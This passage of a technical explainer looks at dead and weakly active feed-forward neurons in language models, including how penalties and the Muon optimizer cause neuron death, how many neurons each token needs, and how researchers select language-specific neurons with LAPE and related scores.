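$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\overline{|h|}$$

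Here $h$ is the product of the gate and the second projection, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every non-zero value towards zero, so a neuron keeps responding only where its response improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Once the gate is closed on every token, the gradient of the penalty is also zero, so the penalty can't reactivate the neuron.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model without a penalty, 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active for a typical token, or about 16%. At the recommended penalty strength of 0.00002, the number fell to 29, or 0.5%. Mean accuracy on seven reasoning and common-sense tests barely changed, from 46.4% to 46.2%, but the model became slightly worse at predicting text. Its loss rose from 2.255 to 2.297, equivalent to an increase in perplexity from about 9.5 to 9.9.

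Cetin and colleagues found that, at the same penalty strength, over 30% of neurons were dead, meaning they stayed at zero for an entire training step of about a million tokens. Stronger penalties produced more dead neurons. Most of the change happened within roughly the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps, much earlier than expected if neurons died at random throughout training.

In the penalised model, the first two layers had the fewest active neurons per token, and activity peaked around layer 6. Without the penalty, the first few layers were also the least active, but activity peaked around layer 13. These are counts of neurons that respond to a typical token, so they don't show which layers contain the dead ones. With software that skips zero activations, the 2-billion-parameter model processed text 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% faster.

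In an appendix, the team reports trying two ways to prevent neuron death. The first was to train without a penalty for 5,000 steps, then gradually raise the penalty to 15 times the recommended strength over the next 5,000. This left almost no dead neurons, but active neurons per token rose to 108 and accuracy was 45.9%.

In the second method, the program updated dead neurons after every training step. For each neuron whose gate had been negative on every token, it replaced the gate weights with a mixture of 90% old weights and 10% random noise. Unlike weight decay, noise changes the direction of the weights, so the gate may open on some tokens and the neuron can start receiving gradients again. Almost no dead neurons remained, and the number of neurons active per token stayed at 29.

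Both methods change how many neurons die without changing the text or the width of the layers, so at least in these models, the number of dead neurons does not measure how many patterns the text contains. The penalty makes these models unusual, though, and OPT's neurons may have died for other reasons.

### How the Muon optimizer can keep updates small

*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) describes another way for neurons to stop learning, which depends on the optimizer, Muon. This problem also affects SwiGLU models, although the derivation for ReLU suggests that models with smooth activation functions should be largely safe. The paper cites DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 among the models trained with Muon.

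Muon keeps a running total of recent gradients for each weight matrix, called the momentum. *NorMuon* (2025) sets out its update in three equations, which amount to

$$M_t=\mu M_{t-1}+\nabla L(W_{t-1}),\qquad O_t=\mathrm{polar}(M_t),\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,O_t$$

where $\mu$ controls how quickly old gradients fade and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The important step is the middle one. One can write any matrix as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how strong the matrix is in each direction. Muon sets all the singular values to 1 and uses $UV^\top$ as the update. Weak directions in the gradient then count as much as strong ones. (In practice, it approximates this result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.)

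This balances the directions but not the neurons. The matrices for the gate and the second projection have one row per neuron, and usually more rows than columns. Write $m$ for the number of rows and $n$ for the number of columns. The squared length of a neuron's row in the update is its leverage score, $\ell_i=\|U_i\|^2$. The scores always add up to $n$, so the average is $n/m$, but nothing guarantees that each neuron gets an average share. Since row $i$ of the momentum is $U_i\Sigma V^\top$, and multiplying by $V^\top$ doesn't change its length,

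$$\|M_i\|=\|U_i\Sigma\|\ge\sigma_n\|U_i\|\quad\Rightarrow\quad \ell_i\le\frac{\|M_i\|^2}{\sigma_n^2}$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the smallest singular value. A neuron with small recent gradients therefore gets a small update, unless $\sigma_n$ is also very small.

Suppose a made-up layer has four neurons with two input weights each, and its momentum rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). The two columns are already perpendicular, so Muon only scales each to length 1. The rows of the update are then roughly (0.71, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0) and (0, 0.01), so the fourth neuron's weights move about a hundredth as far as the second's.

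The effect can then reinforce itself:

1. A neuron contributes little to the output, so its gradient is small.
2. Its row in the momentum becomes small, and so does its row in Muon's update.
3. Its weights hardly change, and the neuron goes on contributing little.

Wild and Anderson used the AdamW optimizer, as did Cetin and colleagues. AdamW rescales each weight's update according to the size of that weight's recent gradients, so a neuron whose gradients are consistently small but not zero can still receive updates of normal size.

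The bound explains how a neuron stays behind, but not why its gradients were small to begin with, and it becomes useless as $\sigma_n$ approaches zero. Dewulf and colleagues measured leverage scores in their own models. Under Muon, the scores formed two groups, one near the average and one near zero, and after some early instability the distribution barely changed. In a version with squared ReLU, the neurons with the lowest scores collapsed early and never recovered. When the team rescaled every row of the update to the same length, a method they call U-NorMuon, the low group disappeared.

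The theory also leads to a prediction that doesn't depend on the paper's own models. If a matrix has at least as many columns as rows and the momentum has no zero singular values, the rows of $UV^\top$ all have length 1, so Muon should give each neuron an update of the same size.

### Dead neurons in two released models

Dewulf and colleagues looked for the same problem in models from other developers, including Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model that Essential AI trained with Muon. They froze its weights, fed it text for 1,000 steps and accumulated the momentum that training would have produced. They called a neuron dead if its leverage was below 1% of the average in both input matrices and its typical activation (the root mean square) was below 5% of the layer's median. The activation condition helps exclude useful neurons that have finished learning, which can also have small gradients.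 Some neurons in later layers did have low leverage but large activations.

By this test, about 5,630 of Rnj-1's 524,288 neurons (1.1%) were dead. A large portion of the neurons in the early layers were dead, but after layer 10 the share was consistently below 0.1%. The audit covered two collections of web text, one of code and one of mathematics, and about 99.8% of the dead neurons were the same in all four. They are therefore unlikely to be neurons that respond only to code or mathematics. The audit did not compare languages, so it can't rule out that some respond only to particular languages.

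The other model, Laguna-XS.2, offers a way to check the prediction about matrix shape. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most feed-forward layers consist of many small networks and each token uses only a few of them. These networks have fewer neurons than inputs, but the first layer is an ordinary feed-forward layer with 8,192 neurons. About 28.6% of the neurons in that layer were dead, again nearly the same ones on every dataset, whereas the small networks showed no sign of the problem.

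That result supports the theory, though the comparison also involves different layers and architectures. Dewulf and colleagues call the audits preliminary. They did not include a similar model trained with AdamW, which would help show how much of the neuron death is due to Muon. Early layers lose many neurons under AdamW too, as in Wild and Anderson's ReLU model, so dead neurons in early layers don't by themselves show that Muon is the cause.

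### Different tests for "dead"

It is tempting to rank these models by their share of dead neurons, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | Test for "dead" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Zero on every token of a sample of over 20 million | Over 70% in some layers of OPT-66B |
| Wild and Anderson | Zero on every token of an 8,192-token batch | 87% of the first layer, 4% of the last, about 30% overall |
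| Cetin and colleagues | Zero on every token of a training step of about 1 million | Over 30% at the recommended penalty |
| Lomeli and colleagues | Row of gate weights less than 1/1,000 of the average length | A large fraction in the ReLU model |
| Dewulf and colleagues | Leverage below 1% of the average in both input matrices, and activation below 5% of the layer's median | 1.1% of Rnj-1, 28.6% of the first layer of Laguna-XS.2 |

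Suppose a neuron responds strongly to only one word, which makes up one in 5,000 tokens. If tokens are independent, the neuron has a 19% chance of being silent throughout Wild and Anderson's batch and virtually no chance of being silent for a million tokens. Its gate weights could have a large norm, in which case Lomeli and colleagues would count it as alive.

The same neuron could still meet the activation criterion in Dewulf and colleagues' test. If its value is three times the layer's median activation when the word appears and almost zero otherwise, its root mean square is only about 4% of the median. It might also have low leverage, because it receives a substantial gradient from very few tokens. Some of the "dead" neurons in Rnj-1's early layers could therefore be token detectors like those in OPT. Listing the tokens that produce each neuron's highest values would help rule this out.

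### Whether dead neurons cost performance

Removing a dead neuron should do little harm, and Wild and Anderson's experiment at step 50,000 confirms this. It is harder to find out whether the model would have been better if the neuron had stayed alive.

Lomeli and colleagues attribute ReLU's poor results to dead neurons. Their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.486 on a set of benchmarks with ReLU and 0.515 with SiLU. They then trained a model that chose randomly between the two functions for negative inputs, and switched it to pure ReLU for the last 5% of training. It scored 0.509, closing most of the gap with SiLU. Training their 1.5-billion-parameter model with SiLU alone before the switch to ReLU also eliminated the dead rows, but they report that this was not enough to improve performance, so preventing neuron death can't be the whole explanation.

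The evidence from Muon is similarly mixed. Dewulf and colleagues designed an optimizer, Aurora, to give every neuron an equally long update while preserving the balance between directions that Muon aims for. Aurora alternates between the two requirements, whereas U-NorMuon equalises the update lengths only once, at the end, which upsets that balance. Both methods prevent neuron death, so both should outperform Muon if dead neurons were what limited its performance.

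At 340 million parameters, U-NorMuon and Aurora had higher average benchmark scores than Muon (45.8 and 46.4, against 45.6), and U-NorMuon also reached a lower loss than Muon (2.561 against 2.591). At 1.1 billion parameters, Aurora again averaged higher than Muon (57.2 against 56.0), but U-NorMuon averaged lower, at 55.5.

Aurora's lead in the larger model also comes almost entirely from one of the eight benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, Aurora scored 38.8 and Muon scored 29.7. On the other seven, Aurora averaged 59.8 and Muon averaged 59.7. U-NorMuon also keeps neurons alive but scored 29.1 on MMLU, so keeping them alive was not enough to produce Aurora's higher score.

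U-NorMuon may lose what it gains from its extra neurons by distorting the update. This has some support, because the accuracy of Muon's middle step matters by itself. In the 340-million-parameter model, replacing a rough approximation of that step with a nearly exact calculation reduced the loss from 2.607 to 2.577, as large an improvement as U-NorMuon's over Muon. But this also means that Aurora's advantage over U-NorMuon could come from better updates in general and have little to do with dead neurons.

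An independent comparison is more favourable to equal updates. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, trained a 1.38-billion-parameter model with several optimizers. The test loss was 2.3587 with Muon, 2.3435 with Aurora and 2.3442 with NorMuon, an earlier method that rescales rows using a running average of their size. NorMuon gave nearly all of its benefit when applied only to the input matrices of the feed-forward layers, and almost none when applied only to the attention matrices. One would expect this if the gain came from neurons that would otherwise have stopped learning.

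Zhang and Lin also proved that rescaling rows can make optimization much slower in the worst case, by a factor that grows with the number of rows. On artificial problems with very unequal rows, NorMuon fell behind Muon as the number of rows increased. Equal updates therefore don't always help, so something about language models must make them useful. Neuron death is a good candidate, but a lower test loss doesn't show that it is the cause.

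All of these optimizers change the updates of healthy neurons as well as dying ones. Cetin and colleagues' noise method is a cleaner test because it directly alters only the silent neurons. It revived nearly all of the dead neurons, over 30% of the total, but the loss barely changed (2.298, compared with 2.297 without the treatment). Accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, which could be chance. But the penalty still limited the model to about 29 active neurons per token, so the model may have had little use for the extra ones. Testing the same treatment in a Muon model without a penalty would show more clearly whether neuron death harms performance.

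## Skipping weakly active neurons: how much of a layer each token needs

Deleting a dead neuron permanently does no harm, at least on text like the sample used to identify it, but a neuron that is idle for one token may be essential for the next. For example, if a layer has ten neurons and each activates for a different tenth of the tokens, activation sparsity is 90%. A program that could predict which neuron would activate could skip the other nine for every token. But none of the neurons is dead, and deleting any of them would damage the layer's output for a tenth of the tokens.

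Real models contain both dead neurons and neurons that are idle only for some tokens. In the penalised model that Cetin and colleagues trained, far more neurons were idle for a typical token than were dead.

### The lazy neuron study

Li, You and colleagues (2023) surveyed activation sparsity in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, an early and broad study. They mainly measured it in T5, a language model from Google, and ViT, a transformer that classifies images. They also checked the language model BERT. All the versions they tested used ReLU.

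At the start of training, about half of the neurons in T5-Base were active for each token, as expected from random weights. By the end, the average was 2.7%, with individual layers between 1.1% and 12.0%. ViT averaged 6.3%, and BERT was below 10%.

Li and colleagues checked whether these averages came from a few neurons that were always active and many that were dead. In the first layer of a trained T5-Base, over 409,600 tokens, about 93.5% of the neurons were active on fewer than 10% of tokens, but none was dead. The least active neuron responded to around 0.001% of tokens, or about four. The other layers were similar.

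Larger models were sparser. In a 32-layer T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer in the shallower versions was that sparse. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage. The number of neurons active for each token still rose, but more slowly than the layer's width.

Li and colleagues then tested possible causes by training ViT on altered data. With every label random, fewer than 10% of neurons in each layer were active, so the sparsity did not depend on informative labels. The same was true when they replaced the images with random pixels. To test whether the model was sparse because it had more capacity than it needed to memorise a finite dataset, they trained it on an endless supply of new random images with random labels. The share of active neurons rose to between 10% and 20% in some middle layers, still far below the 50% at the start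 of training.

The endless random data removes all three candidate causes at once, so sparsity doesn't require any of them, though they affect its level. But such data contains nothing to learn, so the best a model can do is ignore the image, and its neurons may have become inactive for that reason. All of these tests also used images, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

The team's own suggestion is that training itself pushes activations down. Take a layer whose output is compared with a target $y$ using squared error, and let $p_i$ be the input to ReLU neuron $i$. If the neuron is active,

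$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}=v_i\cdot\Big(\sum_j \max(p_j,0)\,v_j-y\Big)$$

At the start of training, the output vectors $v_j$ are random, with mean zero and no relation to each other or to $y$. On average, every term except the one with $j=i$ is therefore zero, which leaves $p_i$ times the average squared length of $v_i$. This is positive, so gradient descent lowers $p_i$. Intuitively, a random output vector only adds noise to the prediction, so scaling it down reduces the error. The argument no longer applies once training has begun to fit the output vectors to the targets, so it explains why activity falls at first, but not why it stays low or which neurons remain active.

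### Top-p and critical sparsity

Most current models have almost no exact zeros, so researchers instead ask how many small values they can set to zero before the model gets noticeably worse. Szatkowski and colleagues did this for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5, without retraining any of them. Their top-p rule keeps the smallest set $K$ of values that satisfies

$$\sum_{i\in K}|h_i|\ \ge\ p\sum_{i=1}^{n}|h_i|,\qquad \text{sparsity}=1-\frac{|K|}{n}$$

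Suppose a layer has five neurons with absolute values of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and $p$ is 0.8. The values sum to 10, so the rule keeps the largest ones until they sum to at least 8. The first two are enough, so the sparsity is 60%. If all five values were 2, the rule would keep four of them, and the sparsity would be 20%. The same $p$ therefore skips more neurons when a few large values dominate.

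The team tried a range of values for $p$, each applied to all layers, and measured average accuracy on nine tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense. Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy, so a model that originally scored 70% could score as low as 69.3%.

| Model | Product | Gate value | Second projection | Layer input | Product, instruction-tuned model |
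|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 22.8% | 33.0% | 28.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 28.5% | 39.7% | 34.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 43.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 50.8% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 26.5% | 28.8% | 28.1% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 37.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2% | 39.6% | 43.5% | 39.4% | 59.8% |
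| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 37.3% | 43.1% | 47.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7% | 40.2% | 52.5% | 54.1% | 68.8% |

Critical sparsity rises steadily with model size in Gemma. The number of neurons in use also rises, as it does in T5. The 1B model keeps about 3,400 of the 6,912 neurons in each layer, and the 27B model keeps about 5,600 of 21,504. The trend is much less regular in Qwen2.5, where critical sparsity is higher in the 3B model than in the 32B model. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Qwen's depth and width don't grow in proportion. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised critical sparsity in the larger Gemma and Llama models but lowered it in some of the Qwen models.

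The choice of vector matters even more. A gated neuron's value is zero if either of its two factors is zero, so the columns for the product, the gate value and the second projection compare three ways of choosing which neurons to skip. Zeroing parts of the layer's input is different because every neuron still runs, but with less information. Choosing by the product always allowed the most skipping. Choosing by the gate value allowed much less, as expected from Yin and Li's point that a neuron with a small gate value can still be important.

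Tolerance also depends on the task. The clearest figures come from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. Its critical sparsity for the product was 83.3% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, and 81.3% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 50.8% on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The Gemma models generally tolerated more skipping on tests where their accuracy was higher, but there was no clear trend.

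Some of this variation is probably noise. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a model that solves fewer than 100 of them falls below the 99% line if it solves one fewer. The averages over nine tests are more reliable.

### How much each neuron adds

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, ranked neurons by output magnitude, which is the neuron's absolute value times the length of its output vector. They also measured how far skipping a set $D$ of weak neurons changes the layer's output. With $a_i$ for the neuron's value,

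$$\text{relative error}=\frac{\big\|\sum_{i\in D}a_i v_i\big\|}{\|\mathrm{FF}(x)\|}$$

The distribution of neuron output magnitudes in LLaMA-2 7B had a long tail, with most neurons adding very little and a few adding a lot. Skipping the weakest 70% for each token gave a relative error of only 0.2 and lowered the average benchmark score by about 1%. Skipping 95% lowered the score by more than 5%.

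The error is so small partly because many small vectors pointing in different directions largely cancel. If 7,700 skipped neurons (70% of a layer in this model) each added a vector of length 0.01 in an unrelated direction, the total would have a length of about 0.9, compared with 77 if they all pointed the same way.

Zhang and colleagues found that the relation between sparsity and error hardly changed between the 7B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. This seems to conflict with the claim that larger models are sparser. Both results could be right if the same error affects larger models less, or if model families differ.

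The number of neurons a token needs also depends on the model's activation function. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same data, the one using squared ReLU lost less than 0.1% of its performance at nearly 90% sparsity. The SwiGLU model was less sparse at the same relative error, although the two performed about equally well with all their neurons running.

In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same long tail in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used prompts and responses that covered seven abilities, including coding, maths and translation. Switching off the 70% of neurons with the smallest absolute values for each token caused almost no decline in performance. When they ranked neurons by output magnitude instead, they could switch off 80%.

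These figures are higher than the 62% Szatkowski and colleagues report for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. But "almost no decline" is a looser standard than a 1% limit, and predicting the words of an existing response is a different test from answering questions correctly.

These results show that the model has a lot of redundancy for any given token, but the skipped neurons may still have a function, because the program chooses a new set to skip for every token. In one layer of the squared-ReLU model, about 7% of neurons were active at a time, and only around 30% of those had also been active for the previous token. Xiao and colleagues also switched off a fixed set of neurons for every token. Switching off just 5%, chosen for their link to one ability, generally made the model clearly worse at that ability.

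### Neurons that are active most of the time

Some neurons seem to be needed for nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues ranked neurons by how often they were active and plotted their cumulative share of all activations. In every model they tested with about 7 billion parameters, a minority of neurons accounted for most of the activations in some layers. In the lower layers of OPT 6B, the most frequently active 20% accounted for more than 80% of activations. The 1.3-billion-parameter models showed no clear pattern of this kind. The team couldn't explain the difference but suggested that these models might be too small for the pattern to appear.

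A curve of this kind is easy to misread because it shows neurons' shares of all activations, not how often each neuron is active. If 80% of a layer's neurons were dead and the rest each responded to 2% of tokens, the most active 20% would account for every activation, even though each was rarely active. This could be true of OPT, which has many dead neurons. Li and colleagues' plot for T5 is more informative because it shows how often each neuron is active. Even in that much smaller model, a few neurons were active on about half of all tokens.

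Frequently active neurons can also be mistaken for specialised ones. When Xiao and colleagues removed the neurons they had selected for general knowledge in Llama, all the other abilities got worse too. They suspect that the selection included neurons that respond to most inputs.

### Skipping neurons without retraining

To save time, a program has to know which neurons will be weak before it has calculated their values. Prox, the method that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, does this in two stages:

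1. It makes a rough estimate of every neuron's value, using only the larger entries of the token's vector and a compressed copy of the input weights. Neurons whose estimated product falls below a fixed threshold for the layer are skipped.
2. It calculates the remaining neurons exactly, with the original weights.

The estimate only has to rank the neurons well enough, because its errors never enter the output directly. In Qwen3-8B, the neurons it ranked highest overlapped by about 82% with those selected using the exact values.

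Liu and colleagues tested ten models and report sparsity as the share of the layer's computation saved, after subtracting the cost of the estimate. A saving of 60% means skipping about 70% of the neurons, and a saving of 70% means skipping about 77%. These are the average scores on six tests for five of the models:

| Model | All neurons | 40% saved | 60% saved | 70% saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
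| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9 | 77.6 | 76.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.1 | 69.7 | 67.2 | 63.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.9 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 74.8 |

Eight of the ten models kept at least 99% of their score at a 40% saving, but only Gemma did at 60%. Savings of 60% to 70% made text generation 1.5 to 2 times as fast on one type of graphics card when generating one text at a time. Prox doesn't yet support the large batches that a busy online service would process.

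The comparison with older methods again shows that gate value is a poor basis for choosing which neurons to skip. On Qwen3-8B, a method that skipped 60% of neurons by gate value scored 59.6, and one that skipped 60% by the second projection scored 73.6. Prox skipped 62% by the estimated product and scored 75.7, almost the same as the full model.

Gemma's results depend heavily on the measure. At a 60% saving, its test score fell by only 0.4 points, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.4 to 946. Liu and colleagues note the contrast but don't explain it. Five of the six tests are multiple choice, so the model only has to rank a few given answers. An error that makes all of them less likely may leave the ranking unchanged. In the sixth, a set of maths problems, the model used all its neurons to read each question and skipped some only while writing the answer. Critical sparsity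 is also measured largely on multiple-choice tests, so it may overstate how many neurons a model can skip when predicting ordinary text.

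## Comparing activation between languages: how language-specific neurons are selected

The set of active neurons changes with nearly every token, so a neuron's response to one French word doesn't show that it has anything to do with French. Researchers therefore run a model on a lot of text in several languages and compare each neuron's behaviour across them. They may look at how often the neuron is active, how well its value predicts the language, or the whole spread of its values. These methods can select quite different neurons from the same model.

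### The LAPE score

Tang and colleagues fed LLaMA-2 with Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, using 100 million tokens per language. They did the same for BLOOM, an openly released multilingual model, but left out Japanese because BLOOM was not trained on it. Their method has five steps:

1. For each neuron and each language $k$, calculate the activation probability $p_k$, which is the neuron's activation frequency on text in that language (for LLaMA-2, how often its gate value is above zero).
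2. Divide the neuron's probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the entropy of the result, which is the LAPE score.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.
5. Discard any neuron whose activation probability doesn't exceed a threshold in at least one language. Assign each remaining neuron to every language in which it does.

In symbols, the second and third steps are

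$$p'_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad \mathrm{LAPE}=-\sum_k p'_k\log p'_k$$

The score is zero if a neuron is active in only one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron is equally active in all of them. Here are three made-up neurons, with natural logarithms and a maximum of 1.10:

| Neuron | English | French | Chinese | LAPE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
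| A | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.32 | French neuron |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.10 | Score too high |
| C | 0.0002 | 0.0060 | 0.0003 | 0.32 | Below the activity threshold |

Neurons A and C have the same score because the second step removes any difference in overall activity. The threshold takes that difference into account. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 for the 70B model.

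The threshold restricts LAPE to neurons that are active on more than half of the tokens in some language. This excludes neuron C, even though its preference for French is not noise. In 100 million tokens per language, it would respond about 600,000 times in French and 20,000 times in English. LAPE would also never select a neuron that responded only to "ç", although such a neuron would be an excellent detector of French (and Portuguese).

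Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons in the 70B model, which is the full 1% of the total. This suggests that they applied the threshold before the 1% cut, or that other neurons replaced the ones the threshold removed. Either way, the method selects a fixed share of neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) explicitly filters out weakly active neurons first.

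### Why English has so few

The 70B model had 836 neurons for English and between 4,980 (Vietnamese) and 6,154 (Spanish) for each of the other languages. These numbers add up to about 34,500, so the average selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons.

Tang and colleagues suspect that English needs few dedicated neurons because it dominates the training data, at 89.7% of LLaMA-2's corpus. BLOOM offers a better test because its data are more balanced. These are the totals from the paper's layer-by-layer counts:

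| Language | Share of BLOOM's training data | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|
| English | 33.7% | 445 |
| Chinese | 18.1% | 653 |
| French | 14.5% | 680 |
| Spanish | 12.2% | 918 |
| Vietnamese | 3.0% | 551 |
| Indonesian | 1.4% | 2,823 |

The counts mostly rise as a language's share of the data falls, but Vietnamese is a clear exception. It has a quarter of Spanish's data and far fewer neurons.

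*Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?* (Basque for "Language-specific neurons in LLMs?"; Sarasua and Saralegi, 2025) applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B with Basque, French, Spanish and English. Basque had the most neurons and English by far the fewest. In a version of the model trained further on Basque text, the number of Basque neurons fell by about 17%, and the numbers for the other three languages rose. The fall supports the idea that a model needs fewer dedicated neurons for a language it handles well. The rise may be partly automatic, because LAPE selects a fixed number of neurons, and others replace those that no longer qualify for Basque.

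The small English count could also come from the score itself, because LAPE selects neurons with low scores, and a neuron that is inactive in only one language scores high. With seven languages the maximum score is 1.95. A neuron with an activation probability of 0.60 in French and 0.02 in the other six scores 0.75. A neuron with 0.02 in English and 0.60 in the other six scores 1.82, although it distinguishes English just as sharply. If a model mostly distinguishes English through neurons that are inactive in English but active in other languages, LAPE will miss them.

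### Selecting neurons by how well they predict the language

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, used a method that can pick up both kinds of neuron. They collected 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's value over the tokens of each text. They then used average precision, a standard score, to measure how well these averages predicted whether a text was in a given language, such as French.

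To calculate it, rank all the texts from the neuron's highest average value to its lowest. If $r_i$ is the position of the $i$-th French text from the top, and there are $P$ French texts, then

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

If two of six texts are French, a neuron that ranks them first and third scores (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83, and one that ranks them fifth and sixth scores (1/5 + 2/6)/2, or 0.27. In the actual experiment, where one text in six is in the target language, a perfect neuron scores 1, a neuron unrelated to that language scores about 0.17, and one that ranks all the target-language texts last scores about 0.09.

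Kojima and colleagues selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest for each language. The lowest-scoring neurons take unusually low values in the target language, so this method can find a neuron whose activation drops only for English. But because it selects exactly 2,000 neurons for every language, it can't show whether English has fewer language-specific neurons than the others.

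In the smallest XGLM model (a multilingual model with 564 million parameters), every pair of languages shared fewer than 5% of their selected neurons. The overlap ranged from 21 neurons for French and Japanese to 93 for French and Chinese, while two random selections of this size would share about 18. It's hard to see why French and Chinese should share the most. In Llama-2-7B, Chinese and Japanese shared the most, as with LAPE.

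The two methods also count different things as neurons. Kojima and colleagues list 1.36 million neurons in Llama-2-7B, nearly four times as many as Tang and colleagues. Counting every output of all seven weight matrices in each layer (four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part) gives exactly this larger number. Under this count, the gate and the second projection of a single gated neuron are two neurons, and nearly half of the total are not feed-forward neurons.

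### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), a paper from September, proposes a method that uses the neuron's full range of values. For each neuron and language, the team made a histogram of gate values over 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They then calculated how much each pair of histograms overlaps:

$$S[k,k']=\int \min\big(p_k(v),\,p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

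Here $p_k(v)$ is the density of the gate value $v$ in language $k$. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common.

The method next divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. Suppose the overlaps for a neuron are 0.85 for English and French, 0.30 for English and Chinese, and 0.25 for French and Chinese. The method separates Chinese from the other two because this leaves a largest overlap of 0.30 between the groups, while either of the other divisions leaves 0.85. It selects the neuron if this largest overlap is below a cut-off, about 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B, and labels it with the smaller group.

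In Llama-3.1-8B, this method found 2,972 single-language neurons and 654 multi-language neurons, for which the smaller group of languages contains two or three. LAPE selected 4,587 neurons in the same model with the same seven languages, but only 989 of them were among the single-language neurons, so the two methods select mostly different neurons as language-specific. The choice of overlap measure matters much less, since three other standard ways to compare the shapes of distributions selected nearly the same neurons.

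An activation threshold of zero can miss three kinds of difference between languages. A neuron's activation may be negative in one language and positive in the rest, positive in all languages but higher in one, or negative in all languages but at a different level in one.

The first kind is common for English. The new method found 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with LAPE's 61, and 70% of the 188 had a negative average gate value on English text. The share was 63% and 72% in the two other models for which the team reports it. These negative values are small, since SiLU never goes below about −0.28. On average, the English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had a gate value of 0.05 on English and 0.69 on other languages. Many of them are better described as neurons for non-English text, like the ones Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2. The method labels them "English" only because it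 names a neuron after the smaller group. They still appear to matter for English, since the model predicts English text much worse when these neurons take their usual values for other languages.

For Chinese, the method found only 27 single-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B but 376 multi-language ones, 232 of which belonged to the Chinese-Japanese group. This group was also the largest in the other models the team examined in detail. The two languages are unrelated, but Japanese uses many Chinese characters.

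The paper compares its method only with two that use LAPE-style entropy. Kojima and colleagues' method uses average precision, which also detects unusually low values. A comparison with it would show how much of the improvement comes from using the full distribution and how much from including values below zero.

The team also tried selecting neurons by the product of the gate and the second projection. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average neuron has a positive gate on about 25% of tokens and a positive product on 50%, and the 50% figure is almost the same in every layer, as expected if the sign of the product is arbitrary. LAPE assumes that a positive value is meaningful, and it became much worse at isolating one language when it used the product. The distribution-based method worsened much less.

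### Related languages and shared scripts

Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250, or 77% of the Dutch neurons and 59% of the Afrikaans ones.

Languages in other scripts shared very few neurons with those in the Latin alphabet and had more of their own: 681 for Chinese, 781 for Hindi and 1,492 for Tibetan. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex writing systems need dedicated neurons. But the choice of languages may explain part of the difference. The set includes six Germanic languages besides English, and a neuron equally active in all six scores at least 1.79 on LAPE, while one active only in Tibetan can score zero. A language with many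 relatives in the set will therefore tend to have fewer selected neurons, and removing five of the Germanic languages could raise the count for the sixth without any change in the model. Tibetan is also probably rare in the training data, and Basque and Indonesian had high counts although both use the Latin alphabet.

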